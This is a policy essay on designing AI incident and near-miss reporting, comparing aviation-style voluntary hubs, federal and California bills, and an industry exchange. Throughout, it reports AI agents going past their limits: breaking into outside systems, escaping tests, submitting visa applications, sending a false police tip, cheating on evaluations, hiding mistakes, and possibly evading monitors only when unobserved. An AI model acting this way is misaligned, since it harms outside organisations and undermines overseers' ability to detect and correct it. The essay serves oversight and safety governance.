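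Shrishak's proposal is close to a copy of ASRS. NASA's *CALLBACK* lists the aviation system's four design principles as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. Shrishak's list has the first three, and its fourth item is a short and simple form. Independence comes up instead in the choice of who issues proof of filing, which a reporter must have if they may need immunity later. Someone has to issue it while the name is still on the report, and Shrishak did not want a regulator to do it.

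Nobody has built this database.

Later in 2023, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues collected the existing arguments for AI incident reporting in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote it quickly, said they were not experts, and offered a set of ideas more than a design. They quoted Shrishak at length, but their own recommendations relied less on voluntary reporting. AI companies would report accidents and near misses to government bodies and to each other. Governments would require some of these reports, keep many confidential, and in some cases protect companies from liability for what they volunteered.

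The post also quotes an older and more exact description of a neutral custodian, from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* by Miles Brundage and colleagues (2020). A third party signs a non-disclosure agreement with each company, collects its private information and anonymises it. A separate organisation can run the database. The reason for this arrangement is that a company that publishes its own failure takes all the bad publicity, while everyone else benefits from the lesson. Removing the company's name reduces the harm to it and preserves most of the lesson.

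The post cites a 2023 survey by GovAI, a research organisation, in which 96 percent of 51 respondents agreed that the leading AI companies should report accidents and near misses to government bodies and to one another. But Stein-Perlman and colleagues knew of no incident reporting policy at any major AI company, though one of them had heard that some companies tracked incidents internally.

Lawmakers have since adopted part of what the post recommended. The EU and California now require some reports, but lawmakers have been slower to offer the leniency. In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* still recommended that policymakers try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

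### A hub at NIST

The most detailed plan of this kind is the AI Incident Reporting Hub, which ARI proposed in *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024). The plan would have NIST set up the hub. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which published the plan, had already called for a national database of AI incidents in 2023. At that time it wanted the Department of Homeland Security to set up the database, according to Virtualization Review's *Scientists Seek Government Database to Track Harm from Rising 'AI Incidents'* (2023).

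The change of custodian makes the plan more like ASRS. Homeland Security contains several law enforcement agencies, while NIST writes standards with companies and does not regulate them. Croxton and colleagues compared NIST's position to NASA's. NIST also has relevant experience analysing reported software flaws for the National Vulnerability Database. The memo discusses CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, but expresses doubt that it had the expertise to deal with algorithmic discrimination or AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction.

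Reporting would be voluntary and open to companies, researchers, civil society groups and members of the public. The hub would start with the definitions used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which cover "AI hazards" as well as incidents. A hazard is any situation that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". This includes near misses and cases where nothing has happened yet, such as a company's discovery that its model has a dangerous new capability.

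Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. They might also get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports, and employees would have legal protection against retaliation. Croxton and colleagues estimated the cost at $10–25 million a year. They compared this with the $73.9 million that the federal programme for compulsory reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure received in fiscal year 2024.

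### How the hub would handle the blocked connection

Suppose the developer in the firewall example reports its agent's attempt to get computing power from another company's server. The hub would accept the report because an agent that tries to use other people's servers could plausibly cause an incident.

Someone on the company's safety team fills in the form. It has room for a lot of detail but requires very little, so a cautious lawyer can approve a short version. The report should make clear whether the event came from deliberate misuse, and what harm it caused or could have caused. Here the agent acted without anyone's prompting and did no damage, but it might have broken into another company's systems. The reporting company asks the channel's staff not to reveal its name to anyone else.

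The staff can follow up on credible threats with questions they could not ask an anonymous source, such as whether the agent had tried other servers first and what in its task had led it to seek more computing power. ASRS keeps the reporter's name only temporarily, but the memo sets no such limit, so NIST could keep the company's name indefinitely.

If the company agrees, the hub sends a redacted version to other contributors, and a rival that runs similar agents can check its own firewall. A company may refuse, but it then loses its privileged access to everyone else's reports. The public gets a less detailed account, which in this case might say that an agent assigned to find software bugs had looked for computing power outside the company, that a firewall had stopped it, and that developers should block outgoing connections by default. NIST could later use the report in a taxonomy of AI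 incidents or a standard.

The same report could also reach people who can punish the company. Under the plan, staff may share credible threats with the leaders of the Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense departments. They might also pass relevant incidents to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues wanted "steps" to minimise retribution against organisations that report voluntarily, but they did not propose a rule like the one that bars the FAA from using a pilot's report to NASA. They also suggested that reporting would earn companies favour with enforcement agencies, which requires those agencies to know who reported. This is a serious gap in a plan that depends on trust. Congress could close it by prohibiting any use of the reports in enforcement.

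### What Congress and California did

Congress has not created the hub. Robusto's memo, written to revive the idea, cited two related bills from 2024. The Secure AI Act, from Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have set up a public database of AI safety and security incidents. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have required a report on establishing a database, and a House committee approved it that September. Neither bill became law. In June 2026 the federal government still had no programme that comprehensively monitored AI incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

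Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, was calling for a national database that companies could report to, and that supporters of such a database included FAS and a Stanford institute.

The programme in Wiley's alert, from a May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would cover only the Department of Defense. The draft's definition of an incident includes near misses, where an AI system's behaviour "could have resulted in" significant harm under reasonably foreseeable circumstances. It would require prompt reports of incidents and give service members, civilian staff and contractors a protected way to report in good faith. But the reports would go to an official of the department that employs these people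 or buys their products. The department would promise not to penalise anyone "on the basis of that report alone", which would leave it free to act on other evidence. The committee approved the defence bill as a whole on 5 June, according to Federal News Network's *5 NDAA proposals that could impact DoD employees* (2026).

California has gone further, but with a different model. The expert report that preceded SB 53, by Bommasani and colleagues, cited ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting, but recommended mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. It also recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because systems elsewhere had collected so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. The hub's approach was instead to define incidents broadly and sort them later.

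The California experts also accepted a custodian with enforcement powers. They wanted reports to go to the agencies with authority over the harm in question, which could then use their existing powers. Under their plan, the government could keep reports confidential to protect trade secrets, and an agency might share anonymised findings with other developers. This proposal is the least like ASRS of the four, but it has had the most influence on a law, since SB 53 follows much of it.

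| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | What they report | What they get in return | What others see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrishak, 2023 | Developers and users, voluntarily | A trusted third party that is not a regulator | Incidents and near misses | Confidentiality, proof of filing, limited immunity from fines | A public database without identifying details |
| Stein-Perlman and colleagues, 2023 | AI companies, in some cases by law | Government bodies and other AI companies | Accidents and near misses | No punishment, and in some cases protection from liability | Some reports, but not dangerous details |
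| AI Incident Reporting Hub (Croxton and colleagues, 2024) | Anyone, voluntarily | NIST | OECD incidents and hazards | A name known only to staff, fuller access to reports, protection for employees | Redacted reports for contributors, less detail for the public |
| California report (Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) | Developers by law, users voluntarily | A government agency | At first, a narrow set of harms | Possible confidentiality for company information | Possibly anonymised findings for other developers |

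### A pilot's slip and a company's system

Accascina knew he had flown through the corner of a restricted zone, his own licence was at risk, and he didn't need anyone's permission to write to NASA. An engineer who sees a firewall block an agent is in a different position, because the evidence is in the company's logs, the company would have to fix the problem, and the engineer may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

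The engineer may not be able to tell what happened without the company's help. In a comment on Accascina's CircleID article, Justin Philip Flores described how a firewall at the Chinese company Alibaba caught an agent called ROME during training. The team first thought it was an ordinary security incident, and traced it to their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records.

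A custodian's promise to waive penalties is valuable to a pilot, who would otherwise face them, but the AI reporting laws in the EU and California fine companies. Shrishak's proposed immunity from fines would help OpenAI but do little for one of its engineers, who would be more worried about being fired.

Shrishak wrote about reporters as individuals, much like pilots, but the reward he offered suits companies better. The schemes in the Effective Altruism Forum post are also mainly for companies, as is the compulsory part of the California plan. The hub is for both companies and individuals. It gives confidentiality to companies that volunteer information and protects employees from retaliation if they report against their employer's wishes. The protected channel in the defence bill comes closest to a system for individuals, though it also protects contractors from losing business over a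 report.

The aviation model fits some AI near misses. Stein-Perlman and colleagues distinguish "organizational incidents", such as mistakes in security or procedure, from failures in a released product and surprises during training. An employee who gives a payment agent a login that can release money as well as draft payments has made a personal slip, and may be the only one who can explain it. ASRS could be a fairly direct model for reports like this.

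Aviation has a separate scheme for companies. In the late 1980s the FAA fined Continental Airlines for violations that the airline had found in its own audit and reported, which gave other airlines a reason to avoid looking for problems or to keep quiet about them. The FAA later created the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which reduces enforcement against airlines that report systemic problems. A third scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, takes reports from employees and stops both the FAA and the airline from punishing them for what they report.

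These schemes answer the objection that aviation learns only from individuals' reports, but they are weaker evidence for a neutral custodian. Under the disclosure programme, airlines report to the FAA itself, so they are evidently willing to admit problems to a regulator if the terms are good enough. The results are also disputed. Stein-Perlman and colleagues cite critics who think such programmes let industry capture its regulator, and a report that found some evidence that the programmes had not achieved their aims.

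Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity, especially after the escapes of summer 2026. He also pointed out that aviation regulators can learn of violations without a pilot's report, because controllers can see aircraft on radar. A pilot who has broken a rule therefore has good reason to file, since someone may already have noticed. An AI company whose agent never left its own network has much less to fear from discovery, so a promise not to punish it gives it much less reason to report. Accascina called this a "very good point" and replied that a common system of record would at least be better than none.

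A hub open to employees could supply some of the missing pressure on companies to report. Croxton and colleagues wanted leniency for organisations that came forward voluntarily, and contrasted these with whistleblower cases. A company that kept quiet might lose that leniency if one of its engineers reported first. This would give it a reason to file promptly, but only if its engineers believed they could safely go to NIST without permission.

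## The case for making near-miss reports compulsory

The companies with the most near misses would probably send the fewest reports to a voluntary hub. A developer whose agents escape every week would be admitting to a pattern, so it has more reason to stay silent than a developer with good controls and one blocked escape to describe. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, point out that a voluntary system also penalises openness, because companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. If the law required every developer to report, reporting would no longer single a company out.

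How the events of 2026 came to light supports this argument. Zaheed Kara's GovAI brief of September 2026 notes that the public learned of them only through independent research, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI companies or by the companies that their agents had breached. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, which emerged in October. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real form on the State Department's live site. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. If it hadn't, officials might never have connected the incomplete forms with a model test.

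Other dangerous industries offer a precedent for compulsory reporting. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some biological research, and argues that the law should require incident reports. But its regime would apply only after a model is deployed, so it might miss events like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.

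### Kara's seven recommendations

Kara's brief recommends seven changes to the reporting laws that the EU and several US states already have. The most basic is to extend the duty to report to near misses. Most current duties apply only after someone has been harmed, and Arnold and Llerena observe that a government will usually hear about mass casualties without a reporting law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses by defining an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so.

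The duty should also cover training, evaluation and internal use. Developers are usually the first to use their most capable models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow. Kara's change would also settle the dispute over whether the EU's duty applies to testing.

Kara wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The voluntary inquiries into some of this year's events, including the Hugging Face break-in, produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. Arnold and Llerena list many that they could not answer in July, including how hard it was to get out of the test environment, whether the prompts put the agents under strong pressure to cheat, and whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. The last question is about near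 misses, and a company investigating itself has an obvious reason not to dwell on it.

An investigating body would need a firm legal basis. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 and modelled on the NTSB. The board found the root causes of a Microsoft Exchange breach in a 2024 inquiry, but it had no subpoena power and rested on an executive order. A departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon breach of telecoms companies.

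The brief also calls for more reliable attribution of agents, since a duty on developers does little good if nobody can tell whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face did not know whose agent was responsible when it disclosed its breach. In October the research firm Transluce said that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI, but it was not confident enough to attribute these attempts to OpenAI, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*. Developers could attach an identifier to their agents' traffic, but an agent that had broken out might drop it, which would leave the developer's own records as the best evidence.

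Developers may not detect an incident until long after it happens, which is one reason to specify which data they must preserve, as Kara also recommends. Hoefer writes that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July and that the company did not detect it until late September. A developer that deleted its logs after a month could not have traced such a tip to its source. The US security agencies' October guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and for reconstructing what agents did, but it is voluntary.

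Finally, Kara recommends trying out safe harbours for early, candid reporting, and making sure that reports lead to changes. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, officials would check that they had done so, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. The EU's rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely. The 1974 crash shows why they should, because United Airlines' earlier warning never reached TWA's pilots.

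### What the duty would ask of companies

Kara's additions could mean a lot of paperwork. Arnold and Llerena would limit it by matching the burden of a report to the seriousness of the event. A broad set of events would require only a light report, and only the narrow categories in today's state laws would require more demanding disclosures. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cyberattack, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to trigger a report, but an event could also qualify without either.

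When a full report would distract from stopping the damage, a company could send a simple notice and supply the details later. It could report less urgent events periodically, and the law could let it anonymise and aggregate them. An agency with rulemaking power could drop types of event that were no longer informative and add new ones. The agency would also need powers to investigate, because officials often won't know what to ask for until after an event.

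Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to share the information. Reports that stay in a state agency with little authority cost almost as much to produce and do much less good. But some state laws restrict sharing companies' assessments of internal use. The EU has more freedom to share, because Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

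A 2025 template from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, includes standard components for a report, such as the type of incident. CSET designed it for mandatory reports but also intended it to inform voluntary ones. Shared components would make it easier to compare a company's account with an engineer's.

### What the federal bills would require

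At least one federal bill would compel companies to report some near misses. Representative Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Developers designated by the Secretary of Commerce would have seven days to report any of several kinds of activity, including a model's attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access. They would also have to report dangerous capabilities in cyberattack and weapons development, even if nobody had used them.

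The bill's near-miss clause covers cases where such an incident was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, but something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. The examples are the conduct of a third party, a user who lacked the ability or intent to do harm, and "other fortuity". The clause does not apply if the developer's safeguard worked, which keeps routine successes out of the system but also excludes much of what ASRS analysts look for when they record why an event did not become an accident. Another clause partly fills this gap by making attempts to get round controls reportable in their own right.

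Moran's bill combines this duty with a protection much like aviation's. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use its contents to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. Officials could still act on evidence they obtained independently. Failing to report could cost up to $2 million a day.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broader bill in the House, has no near-miss category among its "critical safety incidents". LegiScan lists six sponsors from both parties, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and records the bill's introduction on 23 July. The bill uses California's four types of incident but doesn't require an injury for theft of model weights or loss of control to count. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so it is unclear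 what the term covers. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment and recommends adding a definition to confirm this. Even then, the term would probably not cover an attempted breakout that a firewall stopped.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress seems to offer less. Its reporting duty falls on independent evaluators, who would have 72 hours after an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk of certain catastrophes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Press accounts mention no duty to report near misses. According to BagheeraAltered, the draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*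 (2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the text left out some of what the company would eventually like to see in law. Anthropic has since agreed to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

None of this is close to becoming law. Moran made incident reporting a separate bill in the hope of faster, bipartisan passage, PYMNTS reported. But House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, and none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Separately, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process, Hoefer writes.

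### A trigger that officials could enforce

The hardest part of any such law is deciding which near misses count. The EU Code and Moran's near-miss clause both ask what could have happened, and a company that would prefer not to report can usually argue that nothing much would have. A trigger is easier to enforce if it depends on what the model did. One version might read:

> A developer must report any case in which its model, without instructions and against a restriction on its task, tried to (a) enter a computer system outside the company without permission, (b) submit, change or delete anything on such a system, or (c) disable or evade the developer's means of monitoring or stopping it. The report is due within seven days of the developer learning of the attempt. The duty covers training, evaluation, internal use and deployment, and applies even if the attempt failed. It does not cover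 behaviour that a test was designed to provoke and that stayed inside the test.

**A blocked escape attempt.** In the earlier firewall example, an agent looking for extra computing power tried to connect to another company's server. Nobody had told it to, and it had no permission to use the server, so the developer must report the attempt without having to work out whether the server would have let the agent in. Moran's bill would probably also require a report, because the agent sought unauthorised access. The bill's near-miss clause would not apply, because the developer's own firewall stopped the agent.

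Suppose a coding agent is told to use only internal documents but looks up a public help page. It has broken a rule, but anyone may read the page and the agent changed nothing, so the sample trigger would not require a report. It is less clear whether Moran's bill would require one, because ignoring the restriction might count as circumventing a safeguard. The visa applications also began with an out-of-scope visit to a public website, but the model then submitted forms, so the sample trigger would cover them.

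If a user jailbreaks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, the sample trigger does not apply, because the model did what the user asked. The federal guidance similarly excludes actions that an attacker directed. Moran's bill might require a report, since the user may only have lacked the skill or intent to make the weapon. There is a good argument for reporting jailbreaks this serious, but they need a separate trigger because they reveal a weakness in how models refuse requests, not in how developers contain AI agents. That trigger needs a high threshold so that minor jailbreaks, such as getting a model to swear, do not require reports.

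The sample trigger is still open to dispute. An agent told to finish a task by any available means has arguably been told to do almost anything. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI would be excused from reporting only under its own account of what its agents did, and officials would need the logs to check that account against the researchers' account.

An inspector with access to those logs could compare blocked connections and monitoring alerts with the reports a company filed. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department demand records and issue subpoenas. The FRONTIER Act would give annual auditors access to large developers' records, though the auditors would be checking whether each developer complied with its own safety framework.

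The deadline starts only when the company learns of an event, so a company that monitors its agents badly will owe fewer reports. Arnold and Llerena identify the same perverse incentive in laws that tie reporting to risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them. A near-miss law would therefore also have to set a minimum standard for monitoring.

### How many reports

Nobody knows how many near misses AI developers have, but the publicly known agent events of 2026 give some idea of how the number of required reports grows as the rules cover more kinds of incident.

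| What requires a report | Known events that it would add | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or catastrophe | None clearly | 0 |
| Unauthorised entry to an outside system | Hugging Face, three organisations that an Anthropic model entered, and probably the German-language website that OpenAI agents took over | 5 |
| Failed attempts at entry | RubyGems, if the researchers are right, and the Canadian government website | 7 |
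| Submitting or changing something outside without instructions | The visa applications and the Philadelphia police tip | 9, or 28 if each visa form counts |
| Any attempt to get round a restriction | Cheating in tests and much else | Unknown, probably very large |

These totals include only cases that became public. Compulsory reporting would probably add the most cases to the third row, because a developer's own firewall can stop an attempt before anyone outside notices. Reports of the kind of case in the last row could overwhelm an agency. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount. The sample trigger excludes such cases unless the model interferes with monitoring or shutdown. The visa forms also show why a rule should require repeated actions with one cause to go into one report.

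Figures from other fields are only a rough guide. Paper Notes' summary of the 2025 paper *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* puts near misses at 300 times the number of harmful events. It also cites hospital studies in which 82 percent of safety events caused no injury, 18 percent minor injury and fewer than 1 percent serious injury. That is at least 80 harmless events for every serious injury, but only four or five for every injury of any kind. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as harm, and it may be very different for AI agents.

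A few thousand reports a month would be manageable for an office with a budget and experienced analysts, since ASRS has both and receives more than 10,000. But the FRONTIER Act would give its new Commerce Department office no money, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Developers could reduce the load by sending quarterly totals, with a few detailed examples, for attempts that their first safeguard stopped. They would still report successful intrusions and interference with monitoring immediately.

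Officials should be careful about treating a fall in reports as good news. The same commentary points out that training a model not to attempt escapes can reduce their number, but can also produce a model that attempts them only when nobody is watching. Either result would lead to fewer reports. This problem, which has no real equivalent in aviation, is a reason to collect evidence now, while models that misbehave still do so fairly openly.

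### Lawyers' reports and engineers' reports

The main objection to compulsion is that companies will report as little as they can. A candid report describes what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer notes that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Company lawyers will therefore want to remove those details. Unless regulations add more requirements, the FRONTIER Act would make this easy, because it requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally.

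A law can make it harder for companies to get away with such minimal reports. Moran's bill requires them to include any known safeguard failure and to send updates as they learn more. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. Restricting the use of reports in court would give companies less reason to be cautious. These measures should get the basic facts reported, but they are unlikely to make a company volunteer that its staff had been ignoring an alert for months.

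One advocate of a federal database told Bloomberg Government that reporting should be mandatory for high-consequence events and voluntary for near misses. Voluntary reporting would probably make participating companies franker about their near misses. But it would also let the companies with the most to hide report none, which is the problem compulsion is supposed to solve.

A better division would make reporting compulsory for companies and voluntary for individuals. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed a federated system with mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. For near misses, such a system could require the company to report that its agent tried to leave the network, while letting an engineer explain separately why nobody had acted on the earlier warnings. Officials could then investigate events that the engineer reported and the company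 did not, and ask about any differences between their accounts of the same event.

The FRONTIER Act contains part of such a system, since members of the public, including a developer's employees, could also use its confidential reporting channel. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill dropped whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft, so an engineer who used the channel could still lose their job.

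## The case for an exchange run by the industry

AI companies can tell each other what went wrong without waiting for Congress, which has neither created a reporting hub nor made near-miss reports compulsory. On 4 August 2026 a group of them published draft terms for doing so. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), an announcement by the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the draft, describes a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The exchange would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, analyse them and issue advice. Six large AI developers also have a narrower agreement, made in 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

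### What companies can offer

An AI agent runs inside a "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and carries out the actions it chooses. Justin Boitano, a vice president at the chipmaker NVIDIA, called the harness "the flight recorder" in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, because everything the agent does goes through it. Companies own the resulting records, and some can already analyse them at scale. Uber's system reconstructs what an agent did, from prompt to outcome, for more than 200,000 sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. A government office would have to obtain such records and hire people who could interpret them.

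Hugging Face's response to its break-in showed how much a company can do alone. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools blocked the company's forensic work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own servers, analysed more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion. NVIDIA tells the story to promote open models, but it also shows that the victim's own engineers were best placed to investigate quickly.

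Security teams also routinely exchange threat intelligence (details of attackers and their methods), and SAFE's backers expect this habit to carry over. Julien Soriano, deputy security chief at NVIDIA, one of the companies behind the draft, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. The habit may not carry over as easily as they expect, because a near-miss report often has to describe the company's own mistake, while threat intelligence is mostly about what somebody else did.

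The industry's speed is easier to demonstrate. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Open Secure AI Alliance, the coalition behind SAFE, launched on 27 July and published a draft eight days later. The plan for a hub at NIST dates from 2024, but nobody has built the hub.

An industry exchange could also include companies that the reporting laws don't cover. The firm whose agent nearly paid a supplier twice has no duty to report to anyone, but it could join SAFE as a deployer. Its bank, whose duplicate check stopped the payment, could join too, and each could describe what it saw of the event.

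The best evidence that sharing works comes from Anthropic. On 31 July it disclosed that its models had attacked real targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article in CircleID, wrote that Anthropic had not been looking at its own logs until OpenAI's disclosure ten days earlier. If so, one developer's account of a failure led a competitor to find similar failures of its own. An exchange could prompt the same search after events too small to make the news.

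### What SAFE would require

NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Most of them sell security products, computing equipment or business software, and Hugging Face had just been a victim. Red Hat said it took part to free lessons that stay "trapped within individual enterprise walls".

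Companies would choose whether to join, but members would agree to report any case in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and an agent's belief that it was in a simulation does not exempt an event from reporting. Members would therefore not have to decide whether a model meant to deceive anyone, the question that makes California's definition so hard to apply. Anthropic's misconfigured tests would clearly have been reportable.

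The agent that a firewall stopped from reaching another company's server is a less certain case. It accessed nothing, and an engineer shut it down within minutes, so the event would be reportable only as a near miss. If the engineer had suspected what was happening and let the agent keep trying for an hour, the event would have fallen under the third item on the list, even if every attempt failed. But a company that never looked at its alerts would suspect nothing, so its duty to report would never begin. SAFE therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring as much as a law would.

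A member would then follow a timetable, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive set out between them:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells any organisation the incident affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers if there is a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
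| 90 days | Gives an update on what it has fixed |

The early report can be rough because fuller ones follow, much as in the EU's rules. The 30-day report is the only one outsiders would be sure to see, and it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company facing a lawsuit could probably cite those constraints to justify publishing very little.

The draft is stricter about evidence. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists what members might have to preserve, including prompts, tool calls, logs, credentials, approvals, model and safeguard versions, and a complete timeline. In the payment example, the credentials would show that the agent's login could release money, and the approval records would show that the clerk had not approved the payment.

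Reviewers would examine the model and its safeguards, tools, runtime environment, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. They would also ask whether a partner, such as a cloud or evaluation company, had invalidated a control the developer relied on. If reviewers of Anthropic's tests looked only at the models, they might conclude that the models were too willing to attack. With a wider review, they would also find that the isolation had failed and that nobody had noticed. The company under review could correct factual errors but could not veto the findings.

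The draft already suggests some remedies for cases where an agent reaches real systems by accident. Developers could block all outgoing connections except approved ones, have someone independent check that a test environment is isolated, and automatically stop an agent when it is unclear what the agent is allowed to access. SAFE might publish such advice as tests or detection rules that other companies could run directly. These would be quicker to use than a written bulletin, but someone would still have to check that the code worked. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, raised a similar doubt about the alliance's open-source tools in general, asking "how do you validate that?"

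The draft would let government agencies take part as "non-controlling observers" with no authority over the findings. It also proposes independent governance so that no single vendor or part of the industry has that authority.

### Who has joined

SAFE still appears to be a draft. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as the "Current Request for Comments" and links to the proposal.

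The alliance, which NVIDIA started, moved under the Linux Foundation on 2 September. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) welcomed the move in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, having found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed an industry consortium. Companies may now be more willing to contribute because they no longer have to hand their work to a group that NVIDIA controls.

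The alliance had more than 120 members by August, including Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceXAI and the French developer Mistral, as well as banks, chipmakers and security firms. Joining does not commit members to SAFE's reporting rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined by August, and NVIDIA's list of members does not include Meta.

This gap is serious because OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents were responsible for most of the publicly known agent incidents of 2026. A victim that belongs to SAFE could still report a break-in, as Hugging Face presumably would have done, but only OpenAI had the records of its agents' instructions. SAFE would not learn of near misses that never left OpenAI's network.

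The alliance's politics may put off some developers. In its launch statement, NVIDIA urges policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against blanket restrictions on them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, might hesitate to report their failures to a group campaigning on a question that affects their business. But Amazon and Microsoft joined, and the move to the Linux Foundation may make the alliance look less partisan.

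On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting "misalignment", its term for AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. It also disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, all involving systems still in development. According to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026), agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes. OpenAI also argued that decisions about how AI advances should rest on evidence that people outside the leading developers can examine.

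These disclosures are evidence that a developer will sometimes admit embarrassing failures that outsiders had not found. They are weaker evidence for SAFE, because OpenAI itself chose which cases to publish and how to classify them. Without shared definitions, nobody can compare its six incidents with another developer's.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The developers missing from SAFE already share some information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, which the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* made public in March 2025. The forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers.

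The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks that get past its safeguards or ways to poison its training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who might be behind the attempts and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

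A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. It could test its own model against a jailbreak that a competitor found, or monitor for it, but it could not use the report to win the competitor's customers.

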